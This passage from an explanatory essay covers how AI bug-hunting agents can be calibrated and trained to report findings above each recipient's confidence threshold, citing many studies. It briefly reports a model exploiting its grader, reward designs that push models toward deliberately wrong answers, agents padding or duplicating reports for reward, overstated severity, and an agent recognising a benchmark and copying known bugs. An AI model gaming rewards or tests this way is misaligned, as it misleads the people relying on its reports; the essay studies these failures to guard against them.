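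That rule is clearer, but it specifies only the kind of bug to report, not how likely the bug must be to be real. A model could follow it and still report bugs at 5% confidence or withhold them at 60%. The written guidelines for OpenAI's Codex reviewer have the same limitation. A recipient who cares about both needs to state the kind of bug and the confidence required.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice to report everything and filter in a separate pass. It also tells developers to remove old instructions that make the model double-check its work, because Opus 5 already does this and the extra checks waste computation. Developers can follow both pieces of advice, because a program that compares a recorded confidence with a recipient's threshold does not make the model recheck its work.

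Neither guide gives recall or precision figures for the different prompts, and both predate the most recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to re-test any technique that names a specific model before using it on another. Models also differ in how readily they report. The code-review company CodeRabbit found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Opus 5 made cleaner comments but caught a smaller share of the issues than any other Opus setup the company had tried. CodeRabbit warns that its tests of different models aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large is a good reason to re-test the threshold after changing models.

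### Choosing between the two designs

The biggest advantage of separate filtering is that someone can inspect the withheld findings. With self-filtering, a bug the agent noticed and held back usually looks the same as one it never noticed. If a customer later reports a serious bug, the company can't tell whether to lower the threshold or get a better detector. With a record of every finding, the company can look the bug up. It can also lower the threshold and recover old findings without repeating the search.

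Separate filtering also lets one search serve several recipients, such as the bank and the volunteer. With self-filtering, the agent would have to write a separate report for each. If it also searched the code again each time, the two reports might differ because it happened to look in different places.

Either design can deliver a short list, so the recipient's reading time need not differ. Separate filtering makes more work for the agent, which has to write up findings that people may never read, and it shortens the list only if a filter is actually in place. Anthropic says its report-everything prompt can be used without a second step, which might suit a bank with a large security team but not the volunteer.

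Privacy is the best argument for self-filtering. A complete record of suspected bugs would be valuable to an attacker, especially if many were real and unfixed. A record of findings about people can also harm them. If a chat platform stored every suspicion of violence that the agent thought had a 2% chance of being right, almost everyone on the list would be innocent, and a hacker or a court might obtain it. The platform could have the agent discard most weak suspicions immediately and keep a small random sample for a short time so that reviewers can look for misses.

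For bug hunting, it is usually better to filter findings separately and strictly limit who can read the full record. The agent can still discard things no recipient would want, such as complaints about variable names.

Anthropic's Code Review product uses a similar design. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify them to remove false positives and rank the rest by severity. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system, though that figure doesn't show how many of the comments were right. Teams can add their own rules in a file. In one example from Anthropic, the file defines what counts as "Important", allows at most five minor comments per review, and has the reviewer give only a count of the rest. The count takes little time to read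 and shows how much the reviewer left out.

### How asking for more detail can create false findings

Filtering findings in a separate step requires a fuller record of each one, so developers may ask the agent to explain every suspected bug and propose a fix. This can change which bugs the agent reports. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked them to judge, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

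The table shows the share of correct programs that each model wrongly rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

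Jin and Chen call it a false negative when a model rejects correct code, but for an agent that reports bugs, the same error is a false positive.

GPT-4o missed four buggy HumanEval programs with the simplest prompt and none with the most detailed one, but the detailed prompt also made it reject 77 more correct programs. Only about 5% of the extra bug reports were correct, even though half of the programs in the test had bugs. That percentage would be far lower in ordinary code, where bugs are much rarer.

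The models' explanations often sounded reasonable. In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the model claimed a logic error, and in another 14% it invented a requirement that the task didn't include. A reader might need some time to see that nothing was wrong.

The problem occurred even with the most detailed prompt, which put the yes-or-no question first. It may be safer to ask for the judgement in one request and, after the agent has recorded its confidence, ask for the explanation and fix in another. The study didn't test this, and all five models are from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should try both ways on the model they plan to use.

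### Where a confidence number can come from

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to have the model state one, such as "70% likely to be real". Kumaran and colleagues had four models rate their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four, these ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The ratings still helped predict when the models would abstain, so a model that filters its own findings may rely partly on the weaker signal.

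Those probabilities are harder to obtain for an agent that reports findings, because a bug report runs to several paragraphs, while the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single number. A developer could ask the model afterwards whether the bug is real and record the probability it gives to "yes", but would need to test whether that probability is any more reliable for bugs.

Another approach is to run the agent several times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. This fails when every run makes the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that didn't exist. Ten of them were dedicated reviewers, and all ten wrongly confirmed that an attacker could learn the contents of an encrypted message by sending altered versions of it and observing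 how OpenSSL rejected them.

OpenSSL extracts the real key only from the original message. The agents had assumed it would also do so from any altered message that appeared to be correctly formatted. But an altered message yields a wrong key and fails a later check, so the attacker sees the same result whether or not the formatting appears correct. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The results were identical where the supposed attack required them to differ.

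If the ten reviewers had erred independently, each with a 30% chance of wrongly endorsing the flaw, all ten would have endorsed it about six times in a million. But they shared a false assumption, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Reviewers can also agree in wrongly dismissing a finding. Agents unanimously rejected a bug in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 MB. An agent with a different task later found that a 4.8 KB file was enough, and the bug received a public vulnerability number.

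Checking with a different company's model can catch some of the mistakes that one company's models share. In Agarwal's work, such checks removed about five false findings that had survived earlier review and found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first company's models had approved. But different models can also make the same mistakes. Agarwal cites research in which two language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

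Running a test usually provides the best evidence, but it can mislead. One of Agarwal's tests appeared to confirm a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL, but it was detecting a value it had computed itself. Tests can also miss real bugs if the agent doesn't find the right input, as nearly happened with lcms2. There is no equivalent test for a suspected threat of violence, so a platform has to rely on weaker evidence or a person's investigation.

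Agarwal's project had a single operator and didn't measure how many real bugs it rejected, so it can't show which source of confidence works best overall. But it does show why a developer shouldn't treat unanimous agreement among ten agents as 100% confidence. It is better to check how often findings with that level of agreement have turned out to be real.

### Correcting confidence with past findings

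A developer can do this for any source of confidence by grouping past findings by their original score, having someone check them, and replacing the score with the share that were real. Suppose an agent's last 500 checked findings looked like this:

| Agent's stated confidence | Findings checked | Real | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 70–89% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
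| 40–69% | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Below 40% | 150 | 9 | 6% |

If the filter used the stated confidence, a threshold of 40% would send the volunteer 350 of these findings, 220 of them false. Using the hours from the earlier example, she would lose 50 hours. With the corrected confidence, she would get only the 100 findings in the top row and gain 110 hours. The security team with a threshold of 33% would also get the second row, and the bank would get all four.

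The corrected figures are still uncertain. In the second row, 42 of 120 findings were real, so the true share could plausibly be between 27% and 44%, and those findings might or might not meet the volunteer's threshold. Checking more findings near a recipient's threshold would help most.

The checked findings must include some that recipients never saw. Otherwise the lower rows would be empty or contain only unusual cases. This is difficult when the agent filters its own findings, because it may leave no record of the weaker ones.

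With fewer checked findings, a developer can fit a simple formula instead. Kumaran and colleagues used *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would turn a stated 99% on a yes-or-no judgement into about 75%. Temperature scaling would leave 50% unchanged, so it couldn't correct an agent like the one in the table, whose findings were real much less often than stated even in the middle of the scale. That agent would also need a correction that shifted all its scores down.

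Neither method can improve discrimination, as the first section explained.

What counts as "real" also has to match the recipient's definition. Most of the findings that Anthropic sent to curl were ordinary bugs, so a table that counted every bug as real would give badly inflated numbers to someone who wanted only vulnerabilities. The same applies to severity, which agents often overstate. When Agarwal had other agents challenge the severity scores of nine findings, they lowered eight.

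The corrections can become outdated when the agent's model, its prompt or the code it examines changes. If real bugs became half as common while harmless code looked as suspicious as before, the odds that a finding is real would halve in every row, and the findings in the top row would be real about 45% of the time instead of 62%. They would still barely meet the volunteer's threshold, but another small drop would put them below it.

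## Training a model to adapt to each recipient's threshold

GPT-4o became more cautious when its instructions stated a higher threshold, but the threshold it applied was often far from the stated one. Developers can also train a model to apply the stated threshold. Most experiments on this train models to answer questions, where saying "I don't know" is the equivalent of not reporting a finding, so the results may not carry over to agents that look for bugs, tumours or threats.

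These experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines which threshold the model learns.

### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

The usual scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular language model tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The same researchers argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that tests of accuracy reward unwarranted guessing.

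They propose stating a confidence target, $t$, in the prompt and telling the model how the scoring depends on it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. A target of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 90% makes it 9 points:

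| Chance of being right | Average score at a 50% target | Average score at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

(At 75% the penalty is 3 points, not the 2 that the 2025 paper prints.)

This is another form of the cost rule for reporting. The volunteer maintainer gains three hours from a true report and loses two to a false one, so the penalty for a false report is two-thirds of a point and her threshold is 40%. The bank gains 49 hours and loses two, so the penalty is 2/49 of a point and the threshold is about 4%.

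*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical for a general test to base the penalty on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the user and the task. An agent that reports to a known recipient avoids this problem because the recipient can specify how much harm an error would do. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model could also do best at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model will do best at high thresholds and a bold one at low thresholds.

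At least one company has trained a large model with a fixed threshold. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. The model rarely abstained at first, which left training few abstentions to reinforce, so the company began by showing it examples, about two-thirds of them abstentions. It then chose training questions on which the model's attempts had received different scores. After training, the model gave fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on questions it knew stayed about the same.

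Reflection AI earlier tried a five-level reward that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. It dropped that reward because the grader inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this.

A fixed threshold suits only recipients who want that threshold, so the bank and the volunteer would each need a separately trained model.

### Why the first attempt ignored the target

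In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single model to adapt to any threshold. They gave a small model maths problems, each with a random threshold between 0 and 100% stated in the prompt, and penalised wrong answers accordingly. The model learned to abstain, but did so about as often at every threshold. It refused too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that using so many different thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

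*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The first attempt used GRPO, a common training method that samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The final number, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

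Suppose the model responds to a question eight times, with six abstentions and two wrong answers:

| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 90% | −9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but so is the standard deviation, and the division cancels the difference. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the responses get the higher reward, the advantages are

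$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and neither contains $t$. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve the effect of the target, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses instead of 8 roughly doubled the work of generating them without solving the problem.

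### Keeping the target in the reward

He and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. Their method, RLEC, then has to deal with the size of the penalty, which grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. At 99%, one wrong answer costs 99 points, so a few questions with high targets could drown out the rest. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by $(1-t)^b$:

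$$\text{right: } (1-t)^b, \qquad \text{wrong: } -t\,(1-t)^{b-1}, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

The average value of answering becomes $(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$. This is still positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so the threshold doesn't move. A larger $b$ shrinks the rewards, especially at high targets:

| $b$ | Right, 50% target | Wrong, 50% target | Right, 90% target | Wrong, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
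| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

With $b=1$, the penalty never exceeds one point. But a right answer then earns one point more than a wrong one at every target, so the model can't learn about the target from a group without abstentions. In training, a model with $b$ fixed at 1 abstained almost equally often at targets of 10%, 50% and 90%. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned early to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply. RLEC therefore raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

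The evidence is weaker for this schedule than for dropping the division. A version with $b$ fixed at 0.5 came slightly closer to its targets in the final tests. He and colleagues preferred the schedule mainly because it preserved more of the model's ability to answer. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

They trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and reading questions, and tested them on eight sets of questions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. It gave roughly 14 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Models trained by the earlier methods hardly changed.

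This shows that one model can learn to respond to a stated target, but the answers it gave were 81% accurate on average, still below the target of 90%. The shortfall is larger than those figures suggest, because the reward was meant to make every answer at least 90% likely to be right, which should put the average well above 90%.

The method did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which the larger model was right 8% of the time when it had to answer. With this method, accuracy fell short of the target by about 37 percentage points on average, almost the same as with ordinary training. The ten targets averaged 45%, so even a model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by only 45 points. The model abstained more than an ordinary one, but under a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, it would have done better by abstaining on every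 question.

This training helped least when real findings were rare. That is a bad sign for bug hunting, where most of the suspicious things an agent notices may turn out to be harmless and the volunteer still needs the threshold to work.

RLEC does offer fine control. When He and colleagues raised the target one percentage point at a time on difficult competition maths, the abstention rate rose fairly smoothly, even between 90% and 95%, which was beyond the range used in training. This could help the bank, which needs a model that can distinguish a 4% threshold from a 10% one.

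### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to have the model give an answer along with its confidence, and let a program apply the threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues proposed a way to train this called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

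$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

The first term rewards being right, and the second penalises the gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the result. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%. The highest average reward also rises with $p$, so the reward does not favour giving up accuracy for better calibration.

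Wu and colleagues reached the same formula from the idea of a threshold. Suppose recipients' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each recipient sees the answer only if its stated confidence is at least their threshold. If a recipient with threshold $t$ gains $1-t$ from a right answer and loses $t$ to a wrong one, the average over all recipients is

$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = c\,y - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

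which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model as if every threshold were equally common among its recipients. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%. A developer whose recipients mostly want thresholds between 4% and 40% could give that range more weight instead.

Training on maths problems greatly improved how well a small Qwen model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC:

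| Model | Hard maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 0.715 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with the RLCR formula | 0.902 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 0.706 | 0.838 |

The improvement carried over to factual questions, although this training used only maths. But the model answered only about 6% of those questions correctly, and its calibration error was still 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore get better at ranking its answers on a new subject by how likely they are to be right, while still misjudging the likelihood itself. A developer would still need to correct its confidence with checked examples from that subject.

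Wu and colleagues also trained models to give a confidence for each claim in a longer solution, so that software could highlight the claims below a reader's threshold. The grader checked only the final answer, so they had to combine the claims' confidences into one number. They tried two methods, multiplying the confidences and taking the lowest. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of ten steps in a wrong solution, multiplying gives about 11%, which is reasonably low for a wrong solution even though no step is marked as doubtful. Taking the lowest gives 80%, which training would penalise until the model gave its weakest step a much lower confidence.

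Taking the lowest confidence worked better for judging individual claims, with an AUROC of 0.788 on hard maths, compared with 0.741 for multiplying and 0.617 before training. An agent that reports ten bugs also needs a confidence for each one, but its findings are less closely connected than the steps of a proof. One false bug report doesn't make the other nine false, so a grader should check each finding separately if it can.

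### Comparing answers with one another

Confidence trained this way may still be too coarse for strict thresholds. He and colleagues observed their RLCR model giving confidence values only in steps of 10 percentage points. If a model assigns 90% confidence to hundreds of answers, a recipient can accept or reject them only as a group.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, try to fix this with a method called CARE, which rewards an answer's confidence relative to that of other answers. It pools a few hundred recent answers, sorts them by confidence, and finds the cut-off $\tau$ that accepts as many as possible while keeping the share of errors within a limit, such as 5%. The main reward for an answer with confidence $c$ is then

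$$R = (2y-1)\;\mathrm{sign}(c-\tau)\;|c-\tau|^k$$

where $k$ controls how much the distance from the cut-off matters. With a cut-off of 0.5 and $k=2$, a right answer earns 0.04 points at 70% confidence and loses 0.04 at 30%. A wrong answer does the opposite. CARE repeats this for several error limits and adds rewards for using a wider variety of confidence values.

The main measure is the share of questions the model can answer with no more than 5% errors. On maths, this rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE. When the researchers trained on reading questions and tested on other subjects, it rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. CARE needed a pool of answers of the right size. The maths result fell to zero with a pool of 32 answers, which made the cut-off too unstable, and with a store of thousands of older answers, which no longer matched the current model.

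The gains were less consistent for Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model from another family. After training on reading questions, it could answer 5.0% of questions from other subjects with at most 5% errors, compared with 7.8% with RLCR training.

These figures also depend on choosing the cut-off after seeing which test answers were right. They show that CARE can rank answers better, but a recipient has to choose a threshold in advance. A 5% limit on errors applies to the whole batch, not to each answer, so CARE would be most useful to a recipient who wants very few false reports in total. It would still need a calibration check before the volunteer could ask for findings above 40% confidence.

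### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Rewarding a model only for calibration can make its confidence more accurate but its answers worse, because it can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a small model only on calibration, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

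Adding a point for right answers helps only if the calibration penalty isn't too large. Suppose the reward is $y - k(c-y)^2$. A model that honestly states its probability $p$ earns an average of

$$p - k\,p\,(1-p)$$

With $k=1$, which is RLCR, the expected score is $p^2$, which is never negative. With $k=2$, it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On those questions, the model would do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which scores zero.

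The table shows the model's accuracy on reading questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed some of the source texts:

| What the reward measured | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and calibration, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and calibration, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

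Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions, where the model was least likely to be right, as the formula predicts. On one set of maths problems, it reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this problem. A model must earn the highest average reward by reporting its honest confidence, and that reward must not fall as its chance of being right rises. Any reward made by averaging over recipients' thresholds, as in the derivation above, meets both conditions, whatever weight it gives to each threshold. This is a good reason to start from recipients' thresholds instead of adding a separate calibration bonus.

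### Training a separate model to check the answers

It may be easier to train a second model to judge the first one's answers than to train the first to abstain when it should. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. In one, reinforcement learning trained the model to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. In the other, the original model answered every question, and a trained *selector* estimated whether each answer was right. A program showed the answer only if the calibrated estimate exceeded the threshold.

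On questions from TriviaQA, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector did better than using the original model's calibrated confidence:

| Filter | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

For every 100 questions, that is about 11 more right answers and no more wrong ones, which a lower threshold alone couldn't have achieved.

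Terven and colleagues tried three changes to reinforcement learning, which were larger groups, practice at several thresholds for each question, and a penalty that changed with the threshold. Each change helped on average, but results varied too much between training runs to show a clear improvement from any of them. A model trained with a fixed penalty responded to the threshold in the prompt about as much as one trained with the changing penalty.

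This doesn't contradict RLEC's results. Terven and colleagues used 504 questions for reinforcement learning, compared with RLEC's 30,000, and their reward was RLEC's with $b$ fixed at 1, the setting that also failed for He and colleagues. But it suggests trying a selector first. Training three selectors took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours.

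On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector again scored better than the original model's confidence, but slightly worse than answering nothing. At a threshold of 65%, only about 54% of the answers it let through were right. The developers had calibrated it on TriviaQA and hadn't recalibrated it for NQ-Open. Similarly, a selector trained on bugs in web browsers might need new calibration before it could judge bugs in payment software.

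### What changes when an agent reports findings

Language agents that investigate a case are closer to bug hunters than are models that answer trivia questions. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one to state its confidence in a medical answer. The reward is $\log(c)$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. Neither can be above zero, so an agent that could earn zero by staying silent would do best never to report anything.

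An agent searching for problems stays silent by default, so an extra penalty for missing a real bug would count the same loss twice, as it would in the cost rule, and lower the threshold. For the volunteer, a true report earns 1 point and a false one loses two-thirds of a point. If missing a bug also lost 1 point, the agent would score best by reporting any finding it was more than 25% confident in, rather than holding to the 40% threshold she wants.

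An agent whose early reports are mostly false may also learn to stop reporting before it learns to search well. Developers could use Reflection AI's remedy of showing the agent examples first, then training it on cases where its attempts have mixed results. *CalibraRL* (2026) suggests spotting needless silence by checking how often a model answers the same question correctly in other attempts. If an agent correctly reports a bug in six searches out of eight, its silence in the other two was probably avoidable. Using that information to choose training cases would be safer than using it to change the reward for silence, which would also move the threshold.

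A single search can produce many findings, but most of these experiments graded one answer at a time. If the grader gives a whole report one score, nine real bugs may outweigh a false one, and training will reinforce all ten findings, including the false one. Scoring each finding separately avoids this, but it also lets the agent earn more by reporting more. Some calibration rewards, for example, give a full point for assigning 0% confidence to a false finding. An agent could collect thousands of points by listing harmless lines of code as possible bugs, each with 0% confidence. Reporting a finding with 0% confidence should therefore earn the same reward as not reporting it.

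Duplicates cause a similar problem. If one bug is worth three hours to the volunteer, an agent that describes it in five separate reports could earn credit for 15. The grader should group reports by their underlying fault, reward one report from each group, and subtract the time she spends checking the rest. If each duplicate takes her an hour to check, the five reports are worth $3-4=-1$ hours, so the agent has a reason to combine them.

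Counting misses requires knowing which problems exist. Planting bugs provides a known set, but real software may also contain bugs that nobody planted. If the grader treats reports of those bugs as false positives, it trains the agent not to report real problems. For example, if the grader wrongly rejects 30% of real findings, an agent trained for a 40% threshold would learn to report only findings that are at least 57% likely to be real, since $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$.

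The grader also needs the severity of each real bug. If the reward doesn't depend on severity, the agent may spend its time on minor bugs that are easy to find.

### A proposed training setup

The following proposed setup for a bug-hunting agent combines parts of these methods. The parts come mainly from question-answering experiments, so a developer would have to test whether they work together.

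1. The developer collects software with known bugs, including old versions from before a fix and working programs with planted bugs. Some of the software should have no known bugs.
2. The agent searches each program before it learns who the recipient is. It records each finding with a confidence, an estimated severity and the evidence.
3. The training program samples many imaginary recipients, each with their own values for $S$, $V$ and $F$, and works out their thresholds for each level of severity.
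4. A finding goes to every recipient whose threshold it meets. If it is real, the agent earns what it was actually worth to that recipient, $S-V$. If it is false, the agent loses $V+F$. Withheld findings earn nothing.
5. The grader merges duplicates and runs tests on findings that match no known bug. It leaves any that remain unresolved out of the reward instead of counting them as false.

Because the agent doesn't know the recipient while it searches, it can't tailor its confidence to them. If the recipients' thresholds are spread evenly and all bugs are equally serious, the reward can take the simple form derived from Wu and colleagues' approach:

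| Stated confidence | Reward if the bug is real | Reward if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.095 | −0.005 |
| 50% | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 90% | 0.495 | −0.405 |

The thresholds should vary continuously. If the only recipients were the bank at 4% and the volunteer at 40%, the agent would earn the same reward for stating 45% as for stating 95%, because both exceed 40%, and it would have no reason to distinguish them.

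Basing the reward on actual severity also discourages exaggeration. The security team from an earlier example wants to see ordinary bugs above 33% confidence and network bugs above 10%. Suppose the agent finds an ordinary bug that is 20% likely to be real but labels it a network bug. The team will see it and lose an average of 0.8 hours, since $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.8$. With the right label, the finding would have stayed in the log and the team would have lost no time.

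The bank's rewards would be far larger than the volunteer's if both were measured in hours, so the bank's could dominate training as RLEC's high targets did. Dividing all of a recipient's rewards by the same fixed number prevents this without changing the recipient's threshold. The number shouldn't vary with each bug's value, because that would make a serious bug worth little more than a minor one. Rewards also shouldn't be divided by the group's standard deviation, because that could weaken the differences the agent needs to learn from.

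An agent that honestly gives a finding probability $p$ earns an average of $p^2/2$ points in the simple version, so it gains slightly by recording even a very unlikely finding. A small penalty for each entry would stop it from filling the log with weak suspicions. With a penalty of 0.00125 points, recording a finding is worthwhile only if it is more than 5% likely to be real. The penalty should be lower if recipients like the bank want weaker findings.

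The software used in training would probably contain more bugs than ordinary software, and this would make the agent overconfident in real work. Suppose 10% of the items it examines in training are real problems, but only 1% of those it examines in real work are. If harmless code looks equally suspicious in both settings, a finding that deserves 80% confidence in training deserves only about 27% in real work. The developer should either make bugs rarer in the later stages of training or use findings from real work to correct the agent's confidence.

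Keeping a full record might be dangerous if it includes suspicions about people. In such cases, the developer could instead state the threshold in the agent's instructions and train the agent with RLEC's reward. The agent would then withhold weak findings without recording them, though RLEC's results on SimpleQA-Verified suggest that this may fail when real problems are rare.

An agent could also learn to recognise planted code and become very confident about planted bugs but not about natural ones. Bugs that developers found and fixed themselves are a better source, as long as the agent hasn't seen the fixes in its earlier training.

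The setup suits software better than the other fields, because a test can often show whether a bug is real. For breast screening, a developer could use old mammograms from women whose later health is known, instead of planting tumours. Threats of violence are much harder, because a platform rarely learns whether someone it didn't report was dangerous. Invented conversations could give the grader clear answers, but an agent trained on them might learn how writers imagine threats instead of how dangerous people talk.

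## Testing the agent before and during use

A recipient sees only what an agent reports, so she can't tell whether it applied her threshold or missed problems. A developer can find out by testing the agent on material in which the real problems are already known. The same test works whether the threshold is applied by a prompt, a separate filter or a trained model. The parts of the test come from several experiments, many of them on question answering, but none ran the whole test on an agent that reports findings.

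### Building the test set

The developer starts by planting known bugs in working software, among a much larger amount of harmless code. The bugs should range from obvious to hard to spot, and some of the harmless code should look suspicious. If every bug is obvious, an agent will report the same ones at a threshold of 10% as at 80%, so the test won't show whether the threshold had any effect.

Each planted defect needs checking before the test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in five collections of files and had agents review them. Beforehand, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that finding the defect required every file they had listed as evidence. They also recorded which lines each agent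 read. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. A developer who records what the agent reads can tell a defect it never looked at from one it read and didn't report.

Code labelled harmless needs checking too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which repeated Jin and Chen's experiment on more carefully checked programs, counted 195 cases in which a model rejected a program labelled correct. A later review showed that the program was defective in 137 of those cases, and some of the other 58 remained ambiguous. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) warns that a finding that matches no known bug may still be real, so a person should check unmatched findings before counting them as false positives.

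Developers often use another AI model to grade an agent's reports. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had three AI judges grade the same comments from code-review agents. The judges agreed on which agents did better but not on how good they were. Developers can therefore use an AI grader to compare two agents, but not to decide whether an agent's precision meets a target of 80%, so people should check a sample of the grader's verdicts.

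Test sets usually contain far more bugs than ordinary code, which inflates precision. The developer can use the test set to measure recall and the share of harmless items flagged, then calculate the precision for a realistic base rate of bugs. Some tests should also contain bugs at a realistic rate, because an agent may report more readily when it keeps finding them.

An agent may also recognise the test. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and an open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, look for bugs in a widely used software package. In 15 of its 18 searches, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark. In some of those searches, it began by reproducing bugs from the project's public list, which included the researchers' own earlier reports. Using unpublished bugs and blocking access to such lists is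 safer.

### Running the same cases at many thresholds

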